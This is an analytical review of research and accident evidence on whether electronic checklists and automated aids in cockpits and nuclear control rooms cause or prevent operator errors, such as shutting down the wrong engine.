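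The crews who used paper checklists in the NASA experiment can't provide the missing comparison. They worked in pairs, saw only a brief warning and had heard about the birds. The 1998 pilots flew alone and saw a different message. Any of these differences could explain why one group was more willing to leave an engine running.

Laboratory experiments provide some of the missing evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared students who had an automated monitoring aid with students who had none. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18. This is good evidence that an aid can reduce watchfulness, though the participants were students and the aid was not a checklist. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that in earlier experiments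 most people who followed a wrong automated diagnosis had not checked it properly, as the information-gathering view would predict.

Skitka could not make the same comparison for commission errors, because people without an aid have no false directive to follow. A researcher studying checklists can make it, because every crew can receive the same false alert. The researcher can assign crews to paper, memory or either electronic checklist, and record where they look before they touch the engine controls. If the information-gathering view is right, crews with the automatically sensed checklist and crews acting from memory should both look at the engine instruments less than crews reading from paper, and this difference should explain most of any difference in wrong shutdowns.

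## The view that electronic checklists prevent more errors than they cause

Boeing designed its electronic checklist to address a different mistake from the one that concerned Mosier. Accident research in the 1980s had shown that errors in carrying out checklists contributed to a substantial number of accidents and incidents. Boeing's *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995) presents the new system as a solution to the problems with paper checklists that led to such errors. Boorman adds that the designers aimed to avoid introducing new kinds of error.

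Ordinary checklist errors are common. Veillette (2012), in *Give E-Checklists an A+*, cites an audit of more than 7,000 flights in which observers saw at least one checklist error on 18 per cent of flights. In 13 per cent of those cases, the crew went on to mismanage the error and let the aircraft enter an "undesired aircraft state". That is about one flight in 43. (Veillette also cites a NASA study of 60 flights that found an average of 3.2 checklist errors per flight, so the two teams of observers can't have been counting the same things.)

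An engine alert that the other instruments contradict is presumably much rarer, so the designers have a good argument even if Mosier is right. Suppose such an alert occurs once in a million flights and, taking the NASA figures at face value, an electronic checklist raises the chance of a wrong shutdown from 25 to 75 per cent. The checklist would then cause one extra wrong shutdown every two million flights. At the audit's rates, checklist errors would lead to an undesired state on about 47,000 of those flights. Preventing just 1 per cent of these would prevent hundreds of errors for each one caused. But a wrong shutdown can kill everyone on board, while crews presumably recover from nearly all undesired states.

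Veillette also reports that some crews in the NASA study found paper lists slow and awkward and did the items from memory instead. If Mosier and colleagues are right about the dangers of acting from memory, a checklist that is easier to use could lead some crews to gather more information.

### Fifteen errors with paper checklists

Boorman lists fifteen ways in which crews go wrong with paper, and the Boeing 777 feature that addresses each.

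| | Error with a paper checklist | Boeing 777 feature |
|---|---|---|
| | **All checklists** | |
| 1 | Crew skips an item | Cursor jumps to the unfinished item; list does not show as complete |
| 2 | Crew loses its place after a distraction | System keeps the place |
| 3 | Crew selects the wrong switch | Sensed item does not turn green |
| 4 | Crew wrongly confirms an item as done | Sensed item does not turn green; list does not show as complete |
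| 5 | Holding, turning and marking pages takes too much effort | Fixed display with a one-handed cursor control |
| 6 | Crew can't read the list in poor light | Display is readable in any light |
| | **Normal checklists** | |
| 7 | Crew skips one list and does the next | System always shows the next list in sequence |
| 8 | Crew omits every list for a critical phase of flight | No prevention; the missed list appears when the crew next opens the system |
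| | **Emergency and abnormal checklists** | |
| 9 | Crew does the wrong list for the fault message | Message puts the matching list in a queue |
| 10 | Crew skips a list or leaves it unfinished | Queue shows the list, with an amber indication |
| 11 | Crew follows the wrong branch | Cursor moves to the correct branch |
| 12 | Crew forgets steps due later in the flight | System adds them to the approach or landing list |
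| 13 | Crew forgets notes or new operating limits | Crew must review them to complete the approach list |
| 14 | Crew takes wrong steps when related faults call for conflicting actions | System collects the correct steps in one list and suppresses the others |
| 15 | Overloaded crew makes errors during multiple faults | Less mental work and faster completion than with paper |

The 777 design does not prevent the eighth error, because the display can't help a crew that never opens it.

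The ninth error comes closest to the problem of shutting down the wrong engine, but the 777's remedy works only if the fault message is right. The remedy for the fourteenth has a similar weakness. Deciding which of several related faults to deal with is hard, and a system that does it correctly saves the crew from dangerous mistakes, but one that gets it wrong may suppress the checklist the crew needs.

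Since these are errors with paper, Boorman's table omits errors that are equally likely with either medium or more likely with a screen. Myers lists several of the latter kind. Pilots may rely too heavily on the automation, get lost in its menus, or forget about information outside the display they are focusing on. One item, which Myers credits to an earlier paper by Boorman, is that crews seldom use emergency checklists and so may have difficulty with the electronic version when they need it under stress.

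### Replaying two decades of accidents

Boorman then looked for accidents that an electronic checklist would have prevented. The search covered crashes and other accidents with serious damage or injuries between late 1978 and 2001, involving western-built jets with at least 100 seats or cargo aircraft of similar size. It excluded aircraft with three-person crews because Boeing had no experience of how such crews would use the new system. After reviewing several hundred accidents, Boorman selected 81 for close analysis.

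In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed at Detroit, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. The crew had not set the flaps for takeoff because they skipped the taxi checklist, which included the flaps, and went straight to the next list. The takeoff warning system should have alerted them but did not work. On a 777, the electronic taxi checklist would have stayed on the screen with its flaps item incomplete, and Boorman considers it highly probable that this would have prevented the crash.

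Two Boeing employees made such a judgement for each accident. They first estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error. This was 1 if the records clearly documented an error, between 0.40 and 0.75 if an error was probable, and 0 if another explanation was equally plausible. They then estimated the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, assuming the error had occurred. Multiplying the two gave a fraction of a "save", so a 0.5 probability of an error and a 0.8 probability of prevention would count as 0.4 of a save.

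The fractions added up to 15.2 accidents that the 777's checklist would have prevented. A simpler version, with no sensors and no link to the alerts, would have prevented 8.3. A more advanced version that warned crews about unfinished checklists before takeoff and landing would have prevented 19.5.

On these estimates, sensing and the link to alerts account for 6.9 of the 15.2 saves, or nearly half. Removing them to make pilots look at their instruments more would therefore lose much of the benefit. A design like NASA's manually acknowledged checklist, which uses sensors but also requires pilots to touch every item, might keep most of the saves, but Boorman did not assess one.

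The analysis depends on the judgement of two people who worked on the product, one who trained airline pilots to use the electronic checklist and one who was an expert in its design. Boorman says the process was meant to be conservative, but acknowledges that the evaluators "were not unbiased" and that no experiment had verified their estimates. The search probably missed some accidents with checklist errors, which would make the totals too low. Boorman also did not compare the checklist with other remedies, such as better crew training, that might have prevented the same accidents.

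A more basic problem is that the method could count accidents the electronic checklist would have prevented, but not accidents it would have caused. To find those, Boorman would also have had to replay flights that ended safely with paper checklists, which an accident database does not contain. If the result is taken at face value, the 777's checklist would have had to cause about 15 accidents over the same flights to cancel out its benefit. That seems a lot, but Boorman did not estimate how many it would have caused.

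Boorman does not say how many of the 81 accidents involved conflicting cues or a wrong diagnosis. If a crew shut down the wrong engine but carried out every checklist step correctly, that would probably not be counted as a checklist error under this method.

Myers later reported that the most advanced version could have prevented 19 accidents. That figure is a sum of probabilities for a design that did not yet exist, but Myers presented it as a count of accidents.

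### The 46 per cent figure

Boeing is also the source of the claim that electronic checklists reduced errors by 46 per cent in a simulator. Veillette takes the figure from an article by Boorman in the *ICAO Journal*, the magazine of the United Nations aviation agency. Myers takes it from a conference paper that Boorman gave in 2000, and describes the simulator study as unpublished. Both therefore rely on one author and apparently on one experiment.

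Neither Myers nor Veillette gives the number of crews, the scenarios or the definition of an error. The 46 per cent reduction could therefore be a fall from 13 errors to 7 or from 1,300 to 700. It is also unclear whether any crew faced a misleading alert. Boorman's accident paper does not mention the result, although it was written to find firmer evidence than the favourable reports of instructors and pilots.

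Other comparisons of accuracy have had mixed results. Myers describes a 1998 study in which 20 Boeing 747 crew members searched for information and calculated aircraft performance. They gave 1.3 times as many correct answers with electronic documents as with paper, and took half as long. But in *A Feedback Intervention to Increase Digital and Paper Checklist Performance* (2011), pilots in a flight simulator initially completed 38 per cent of items correctly with paper checklists and 39 per cent with digital ones. Both figures rose to nearly 100 per cent once the pilots received feedback after their flights. Neither study tested how participants responded to conflicting cues.

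### The New Zealand air force trial

*Digital vs Paper-Based Checklists in High Performance Single Pilot Aircraft* (Barron, 2022) reports a randomised comparison in a simulator of the T-6C Texan II, a training aircraft with no autopilot. Ten New Zealand air force pilots used the paper handbook, and ten used a checklist app with identical wording on a tablet strapped to the leg. Pilots had to double-tap each step in the app, so no item turned green on its own.

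In the first scenario, the landing gear would not come down. In the second, one of two avionics computers failed while the aircraft was in cloud. Pilots found the right checklist much faster with the app than with paper, taking an average of 17 seconds instead of 56 in the first scenario and 14 instead of 69 in the second. The time they took to complete the checklist did not differ significantly in either scenario. It averaged 701 seconds with the app and 906 with paper in the first (p = 0.19), and 210 seconds with the app and 204 with paper in the second (p = 0.84).

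The clearest difference was in errors of the kind Boorman describes. With paper, Barron recorded 17 cases of pilots losing their place and eight of steps out of sequence, and with the app he recorded none of either. However, one pilot in the app group did complete a checklist out of sequence. Barron discarded that pilot's first-scenario timing, along with that of another app pilot who had selected the wrong checklist, which may have made the app's average time look better than it was.

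Barron developed the app, and the pilots, who widely disliked the paper handbook, knew why he was testing a replacement. This could have affected their workload ratings, which favoured the app. The flying results were mixed. Pilots using paper held their altitude within a narrower band in the first scenario, while those using the app had fewer large roll deviations in the second. Barron ran 16 statistical tests, so one or two such differences could easily be due to chance.

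Both faults were real and no alert pointed to a healthy system, so the trial did not test conflicting cues. But the app's layout did lead one pilot to the wrong procedure, an error that keeping the pilot's place in a checklist does not prevent. The instruction applied to pilots who were "unable to lower the gear handle", and the screen put "gear" and "handle" on separate lines. The pilot, who could not lower the gear but could still move the handle, read it as "unable to lower the gear" and opened a checklist that did not apply.

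### When the system moves the switches

*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021), a study at Delft University of Technology, compared a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist with a more automated version that moves many of the switches itself once the pilot presses a button. Twelve airline pilots, six with each version, dealt with an electrical failure and a hydraulic failure while imagining that a colleague was flying. No group used a paper checklist.

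The median time spent on the checklists fell by 31.3 per cent for the electrical failure, from 729 to 501 seconds, and by 42.0 per cent for the hydraulic failure, from 322 to 187 seconds. These figures exclude time spent on other things, such as thinking about the fault. The total time until the pilots had finished all the checklists fell by 27.7 and 31.0 per cent, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

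Even the savings in checklist time are statistically borderline. The p-values that Linskens and colleagues report, 0.033 and 0.046, match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted that automation would save time, but a two-sided test gives about 0.065 and 0.093.

Linskens and colleagues did not measure accuracy, partly because both versions required pilots to complete every step correctly unless they overrode it. They also did not study automation bias. Pilots' ratings of their own situational awareness did not differ significantly between the two versions, although the medians were lower with the automated one. Its users all wanted more feedback about what the automation had done.

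The alerts in both scenarios reflected genuine failures, so the pilots did not have to reject a misleading cue, but they did have to consider information that was not in the checklist. After the electrical failure, the checklist called for landing at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest airport offered only an area navigation approach, which some airlines do not allow with that failure. None of the twelve pilots considered whether the approach was still permitted, even those whose own airlines prohibited it. This fits Mosier's concern about information that a decision aid leaves out, but the oversight occurred with both versions of the checklist, and pilots using a paper checklist might have made it too.

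The Delft design would also leave the most dangerous step in an engine emergency to the pilots. Linskens and colleagues excluded from automation any irreversible actions and those that both pilots must confirm, including moving an engine's thrust or start lever. The time savings therefore come from less drastic steps and are not evidence that a crew should shut down an engine more quickly.

The same paper cites a NASA trial that came closer to testing a conflict between cues. Its scenarios included a blockage in the pitot-static system, which supplies the air pressures used to measure airspeed and altitude. Such a blockage can make instruments disagree. NASA's combination of system diagrams and shortened electronic checklists reduced completion time by 25 per cent, but that figure does not show whether pilots diagnosed the blockage more accurately.

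### Computer-based procedures in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators also follow written procedures in emergencies, and many newer control rooms display them on screens. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, by Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, describes how these systems can keep the operator's place, show live plant readings and select the right branch. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, argue that they help operators carry out complex procedures more accurately and efficiently, which is much the same case that Boorman makes for the 777.

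Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared paper emergency procedures with two computerised versions. Twenty engineering students handled a simulated steam generator leak with each of the three versions in turn. One computerised version showed images of the paper pages with links between them. The other also displayed the readings and controls needed for each step. Mental workload fell as automation increased, and performance was good with the most automated version.

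But the students also knew less about the state of the plant. The researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked questions about it. Compared with paper, the most automated version lowered the students' scores by 0.19 for noticing important information and by 0.18 for predicting what would happen next. The scores seem to be the share of questions answered correctly, which would make these drops of 19 and 18 percentage points. The page images alone lowered the first score by 0.09, so part of the loss may come from working on a screen rather than from automation.

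This is better evidence for Mosier's view than the pilots' self-ratings at Delft, because the questions had right and wrong answers. It also suggests that both sides could be correct. An operator with a good computerised procedure may do the task more easily but learn less about the plant, and that gap in knowledge would matter most if the procedure were the wrong one. Qing and colleagues did not test that case. They describe no false alarm or misleading reading, and their participants had never operated a reactor's control system.

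More recent experiments mostly compare one computerised version with another. In *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, Hall, Boring and colleagues randomly assigned 27 participants to three such versions, with no paper group. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* compares a system that acts on the operator's command with one that acts by itself except in certain situations. Students using the second system responded faster to a secondary task (10.1 seconds against 12.5) but felt more time pressure (rated 28 out of 100 against 19).

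That paper also compares its results with an earlier experiment without automation. Average workload was 22 out of 100 with the first automated system and 31 without automation. However, the earlier participants worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order, so automation may not explain the difference. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, likewise found that more automation did not consistently reduce workload and that its performance benefits varied by task. The two reports use the same pair of automation settings and many of the same questionnaires, and may draw on the same experiment. Both concern how operators carry out a given emergency procedure, and neither reports a test in which that procedure was wrong for the plant.

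*Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports that participants using digital displays made 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25 per cent. Some clicked the wrong window or button, and some confused displays with nearly identical labels, such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". The experiment had no group using paper, so it can't show whether digital displays caused more errors than they prevented. But some of these mistakes happen before the procedure can help. An operator who reads the temperature from the wrong display can carry out every later step correctly and still take the wrong action.

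## The view that misdiagnosis, not the checklist's medium, is the problem

Pilots can also misdiagnose a fault before they open any checklist. This could explain the errors in NASA's simulated bird strike, because the crews had to decide for themselves which checklist they needed.

If most wrong shutdowns begin with a misdiagnosis, changing the kind of checklist will do little to prevent them. The main evidence comes from Burian's research on emergency checklists, a small study of airline pilots, and several accident investigations.

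### Alerts that name a symptom

In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian gives the example of a crew that sees an alert for low oil pressure and opens the Low Oil Pressure checklist. The oil pressure is low because the engine has stopped, so the crew should be using the checklist for the loss of an engine. The alert is accurate and the checklist matches it, but the crew has treated a symptom as the fault.

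Burian writes that crews often make this mistake in simulator training. Instructors at several airlines described a similar mistake with the movable panels on the front edge of the wing. When the panels have extended unevenly, crews open the checklist for trouble moving them instead of the one for uneven extension.

The research behind these examples drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, observation of about as many pilots in simulator training, and incident and accident reports. Burian also analysed checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines, and found that they rarely gave crews extra information for telling similar faults apart. A line telling crews to check whether the engine was still running might be enough to catch the oil pressure mistake. But Burian gives no error rates, so it is unclear how frequent "often"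 is.

In *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian (2014) later looked more closely at faults that have no alert of their own, examining 11 sets of checklists from seven North American airlines. A blockage in the pitot-static system can set off many alerts, none of them specific to the blockage. Very few of the checklists for those alerts referred to the unreliable airspeed checklist, which deals with the underlying problem.

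Similarly, across four aircraft types, ten checklists for alerts that a fuel leak can cause did not suggest looking for a leak. In 8 of 15 such checklists for the Airbus A320 and the CRJ700 regional jet, at least one airline told its crews to consider a leak while another airline flying the same aircraft did not. Burian acknowledges that some of the omissions may be deliberate, since it may be too late to do much about a leak by the time certain alerts appear. Because this was a review of documents, it shows where crews could be misled, but not how many are.

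For smoke and fire, the industry made diagnosis less important. *Un-alerted Smoke and Fire* (Burian, 2015) explains that handbooks used to have separate checklists for smoke from the air conditioning, the electrical system and other sources, and that some crews used the wrong one because they could not tell which kind of smoke they had. In about 2005 an industry committee proposed a single checklist that starts by isolating the most likely sources, whether or not they are the cause. Ten of the 11 handbooks in Burian's sample had adopted a combined list. The committee wanted these first steps to be quick, simple and reversible, which is hard to copy for engine trouble because a crew can't shut down both engines as a precaution.

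Crews can also identify a fault correctly and still fail to find the right checklist. In 1980, the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. A checklist that opened automatically would have spared the crew the search, though it might not have saved the aircraft. Burian calls automatic presentation "a distinct advantage" of electronic checklists linked to sensors, so her work does not support the claim that the medium is irrelevant.

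### Fifteen pilots and a poster

In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Howard Au tested how well Boeing 737 pilots at a large US airline could identify a fault and recall the emergency steps for it. Au seated 16 pilots, one at a time, in front of a poster of the flight deck and told them the research concerned the 737's alerting system, so they would not expect a memory test. One pilot guessed the real purpose, which left 15.

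Au described a normal flight and then the signs of a fault, and asked each pilot to respond as they would in the air. The pilots had their airline's quick reference handbook and could choose any checklist in it. There were five scenarios:

- an engine start that the crew must abandon
- a surging engine, in which disturbed airflow causes bangs and high exhaust temperatures
- a rapid loss of cabin pressure
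- runaway stabiliser trim, in which a control surface on the tail moves without a command
- the failure of both engines

None of these faults had a light of its own, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong from the cues.

Au counted 23 errors in choosing a checklist in 75 trials (15 pilots with five scenarios each), and attributed 20 of them to fixation on a single cue. Most of the errors occurred in the scenario with a surging engine, where only one pilot chose the right checklist unaided and a second found it after Au happened to mention "surging". Pilots who were most worried by the bangs tended to choose the checklist for fire and severe damage, while those who paid most attention to the exhaust temperature chose checklists for overheating.

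The abandoned start closely resembled Burian's example. The cues were a low oil pressure light that stayed on and a gauge that showed no pressure. Ten pilots went straight to the correct checklist, four opened the one for low oil pressure, and one thought no checklist was needed.

Two of the four pilots who opened the wrong checklist then corrected themselves. It included steps for an engine shutdown in the air, such as balancing the fuel and preparing for a single-engine landing, which they realised made no sense on the ground. Another pilot read the irrelevant steps aloud but skipped them until reaching the one that shut down the engine.

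This counts against the view that everything is settled before the checklist opens, because the checklist's contents gave these pilots a second chance to get the diagnosis right. The medium could matter, because an electronic checklist that skipped the irrelevant steps would be quicker but would also remove the clue that two pilots used. Au did not test this, since every pilot had the same handbook.

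The pilots also made mistakes in the memory items, mostly after both engines failed. Many added steps, such as advancing the thrust levers, and some were willing to let the engines overheat while restarting them. Au cites a United Airlines study of emergency descents, in which crews working from memory sometimes forgot to extend the speedbrakes, panels that help an aircraft descend faster. Crews who read the steps took longer to finish the checklist but reached a safe altitude sooner. Either a paper or an electronic checklist would have helped in these cases.

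Au's error rates are weak evidence of how often pilots misdiagnose faults in flight. The gauges on a poster do not move, so the pilots relied on the cues that Au described, and a single word changed one pilot's answer. They also worked alone, without the stress of a real emergency. Their task was to identify the kind of fault, but a crew that shuts down the wrong engine may know what kind of fault it has and be mistaken only about which engine has it.

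### Three crews that chose the wrong engine

Accidents provide evidence on that mistake. In each of the three below, a twin-engine aircraft had trouble with one engine and the crew reduced or withheld power on the other. (A feathered propeller has its blades turned edge-on to the airflow and produces no thrust.)

| | Kegworth, 1989 | TransAsia 235, 2015 | Transair 810, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty engine** | Left | Right | Right |
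| **Cues to the faulty engine** | Unsteady fan speed and fuel flow, high temperature, strong vibration | Right propeller feathered automatically | At first a thud, a swing to the right and a drop in the right engine's thrust reading; later no clear cue |
| **What the crew relied on** | Ideas about where the smoke came from, and the first officer's reading of the instruments | Unclear; the pilot flying acted without waiting for a cross-check | The first officer's judgement, with both engines near idle |
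| **Guidance** | Training, which the crew's quick reaction went against; checklist not yet begun | Procedures for identifying the failure, which the crew did not carry out | Checklist not yet begun, and not designed to identify the engine |

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing towards Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes severe vibration and a smell of burning, but no fire warning or other alert on the flight deck. The captain thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin and, from what he knew of the air conditioning, suspected the right engine. He asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say the left, then said the right. The captain ordered him to throttle it back, 19 seconds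 after the vibration started.

The shuddering stopped within two seconds, which persuaded both pilots that they had found the faulty engine. They had already reached this conclusion when the first officer said he was about to start the checklist for engine failure and shutdown. Radio calls interrupted him, and the crew shut down the right engine about two minutes after the blade broke. The left engine kept running until the aircraft was 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, then lost power. The crash killed 47 people.

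The displays may have misled this crew, but no automated directive did, and no checklist had yet played a part. The vibration gauge was on a smaller secondary display, with no digital figure and no warning light for high readings. It showed strong vibration in the left engine for minutes after the crew had throttled back the right one. The captain later tried to review the indications they had seen, but a message from air traffic control cut the discussion short.

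The pilots of Transair 810, a cargo flight that left Honolulu on a July night in 2021, initially diagnosed their engine problem correctly. Within five seconds of a thud, both had identified the right engine of their Boeing 737-200 as the one losing thrust. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the first officer then slowed the aircraft by reducing power on both engines to near idle. The captain was busy on the radio, where he needed almost two minutes to make the controller understand the emergency.

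With both engines near idle, the aircraft no longer swung to one side and the two thrust readings were almost the same. About four minutes after the thud, the captain asked which engine had the problem, and the first officer said the left. The captain accepted this and later told investigators that the first officer "never makes a mistake". For the rest of the flight they relied on the damaged right engine, while the healthy left one stayed near idle. The aircraft came down in the sea, and both pilots survived.

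The captain called for the checklist only after this mistake, and the first officer never got beyond the conditions for using it. Finishing it might not have helped. The NTSB noted that the list seemed to be written for an aircraft that was still pulling to one side, and that it had no step for advancing the left thrust lever to see whether the engine responded. Burian found the same gap in checklists generally. But the agency also thought the pilots might have remembered their first diagnosis if they had started the list earlier.

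An electronic system might have helped the pilots of Transair 810 more. If it had detected the loss of thrust and kept "right engine" on the screen, as in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's example of a fire checklist, it would have shown them the fact they forgot. The medium could therefore matter a good deal for this kind of misdiagnosis.

The first officer's account was unreliable. He told investigators that he remembered "very clearly" thinking at first that the left engine had failed, and that the aircraft had pulled to the left. The recorders showed the opposite on both points. Like the pilots in the 1998 study who remembered fire indicators that had never appeared, he seems to have recalled evidence that fitted what he had come to believe.

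TransAsia 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72-600, crashed in Taipei in February 2015, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. AINonline's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016) reports the official finding that an intermittent fault in the right engine's autofeather unit might have caused the aircraft to feather that propeller without a command. The pilot flying announced a reduction in power on the left engine about a second before the right propeller fully feathered. The other pilot asked for a cross-check. According to FlightGlobal, the crew did not follow the procedures for identifying the failure, and the pilot flying reduced the left engine's power. AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure* reports that the captain then shut down the left engine, which was working.

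The automation had no good reason to feather the right propeller, but once it did, the right engine produced no useful thrust, and a crew that followed the automation would not have shut down the left engine. Metroforensics' *TransAsia Plane Crashed in February After Faulty Sensor, Errors by Pilots* (2015) reports that Thomas Wang, who led Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, said the pilot "called it wrong" in asking for engine 1, the left one. Too much trust in an automated indication therefore doesn't explain this shutdown. It is less clear that the pilot saw the correct indication and rejected it, because the decision came so fast that the pilot may not have taken it in.

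### Too many alerts

The crew of Qantas 32, an Airbus A380 that lost an engine after leaving Singapore in 2010, faced a different difficulty. The damage affected many systems and produced a vast number of alerts, each of which could call for its own checklist. The crew landed safely, but Burian cites the flight as a case in which they delayed landing to complete several of these checklists.

At the other extreme, an Aloha Airlines crew in 1988 had 13 minutes to land after losing part of the fuselage. They completed all or parts of 17 checklists, largely from memory. Burian asks whether crews in a situation like Qantas 32's should try to complete every checklist or as many as they can, and says pilots could benefit from guidance on this.

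With so many alerts, part of diagnosis is deciding which ones come from the original damage and which come from its consequences. A paper handbook can't help much with that because it can't detect what has failed. Burian thinks electronic systems that rank the alerts greatly help pilots in complicated emergencies, though the ranking is limited by what the designers foresaw.

### Why misdiagnosis is only part of an explanation

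Accident reports can make misdiagnosis look like a more complete explanation than it is. Investigators know which engine failed before they ask what the crew should have noticed. At Kegworth, recordings showed them that the right engine had been running steadily. The pilots had 19 seconds in a shaking aircraft, and the captain said he had looked at the instruments but got no clear indication from them.

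The accidents also have no comparison group. Crews who face similar cues and choose the right engine are rarely the subject of a long report, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the crashes or compare the rates for paper and electronic checklists. Kegworth and Transair 810 do show that experienced pilots can pick the wrong engine before they start a checklist and without an alert prompting them to. Electronic checklists are therefore not necessary for the error, though Mosier and colleagues did not claim they were.

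They could accept all three cases. Saying that a crew misdiagnosed a fault identifies when the crew went wrong, but not why. Mosier would answer that the pilots gathered too little information, which fits well with how quickly the crews at Kegworth and Taipei made their decisions. But these accidents count against the idea that automation has to be the reason for the haste, because vibration, smoke and a sudden loss of thrust close to the ground can hurry a crew just as much.

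Whether the checklist's medium affects diagnosis also depends on the design. On the Boeing 777, the fault message queues the checklist, so the system has done part of the diagnosis before the crew starts reading. This method would give Burian's crew the wrong checklist if a stopped engine triggered only the low oil pressure message, but the right one if the designers had anticipated the problem and suppressed that message in favour of one for engine failure.

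## Whether operators overlook contrary evidence or discount it

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of an alert may never have looked at the gauges that contradicted it, or may have read them correctly but trusted the alert more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

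The remedy depends on whether pilots overlook contrary evidence or discount it. A checklist could make them look at evidence they would otherwise miss, for example by having them read out the engine's temperature before they cut off its fuel. But if they already look and discount what they see, another gauge or checklist item would only give them more evidence to discount. Mosier's explanation of the NASA shutdowns also depends on the answer, because gathering less information can harm a crew only if the missing information would have changed their minds.

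The two explanations overlap, since people who think highly of a system also have less reason to check it. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to find out what people knew when they acted.

### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

Skitka had 80 undergraduates complete eight short computer-simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of the students, an automated aid showed these events on the screen, along with the action to take.

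The eight flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the map and gauges were always right. Afterwards, all 40 students in the aided group remembered that the gauges were accurate.

Besides missing far more of the unannounced events than students without the aid, the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in that analysis, only one followed none of them, and nine followed all six. (The report gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent, while the published article gives 59 per cent. The lower figure fits the group's average of 2.44 misses out of six. The higher one may be a slip, since 65 per cent is the rate at which students followed the wrong instructions.)

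Most of these students probably pressed the button without checking the gauges, since the gauges were in the opposite corner of the screen from the target they were tracking. They are unlikely to have seen the gauges and discounted them. They knew the gauges were never wrong, and on average they thought the aid's instructions were right only 82 per cent of the time (the true figure was 94), so a student who noticed a conflict had good reason to follow the gauge. The experiment did not record where the students looked, so this explanation is an inference from what they knew.

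Students could also score well without checking the aid. A student who followed every instruction and ignored everything else would have got 88 of the 100 events right. Students with the aid averaged 88.67, while those who had to watch the gauges and map themselves averaged 83.68. The aid made students more accurate overall but much less accurate on the few events where it failed.

Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who gave higher estimates of how often it was wrong followed fewer (−0.44). This negative correlation appears to mean that students who considered the aid less reliable made fewer errors, perhaps because people who expect a system to fail look at the gauges more. Skitka interpreted it the opposite way, as showing that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest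 errors.

### Choosing between the computer and the gauges

Skitka then tested for discounting more directly by making the contrary evidence impossible to overlook. Seventy students read a scenario, modelled on the emergency in the NASA simulator, in which they heard a bang and smelled smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. A computer message showed a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting that engine down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students first had to confirm that they understood what each source implied.

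They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario. The versions differed in how far away the nearest airport was and in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges. Each source was 50 per cent reliable, 80 per cent reliable, or better than that. (The report gives the top figure as 99 per cent in some places and 90 in others.)

The students sided with the computer about as often as with the gauges, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). They mostly followed the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. If people give automation extra weight, the students should have sided with the computer more often.

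The students' average score was near zero, but individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people prefer automated information and others prefer gauges. The two clusters could also have formed without anyone rejecting better evidence. A student who always follows the more reliable source, and picks the computer in the six versions where the two are equally reliable, sides with the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of +0.33. A student who picks the gauges in those six versions instead scores −0.33.

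In two more scenarios, students tended to side with whichever source called for action. In one, 69 students imagined driving home when either the car's computer or its gauges indicated an overheating engine and the other source showed nothing wrong. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor and facing the same kind of conflict. Again, neither group favoured the computer on average (−0.01 and 0.04). In the reactor scenario, students sided with the computer about 68 per cent of the time when it called for a shutdown, and with the gauges about 69 per cent of the time when the gauges did.

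An engine fire alert requires action and a normal gauge reading does not, so some apparent deference to automation on the flight deck could be a preference for acting. The aircraft scenario could not have revealed this preference, because the students had to shut down one engine or the other.

Acting on the less reliable source can be sensible, although Skitka treats it as less rational. Suppose a computer that is right 80 per cent of the time reports that a reactor is overheating, while gauges that are right 90 per cent of the time show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and there was an even chance of overheating beforehand, the odds of overheating are 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The probability is far lower if overheating is rare. Few supervisors would keep the reactor running at a 31 per cent risk of overheating if a mistake could release radioactivity.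 The students seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. Their preference for a shutdown was much stronger when an overheating reactor would endanger the public, and in the car scenario their preference for stopping disappeared when the neighbourhood was dangerous.

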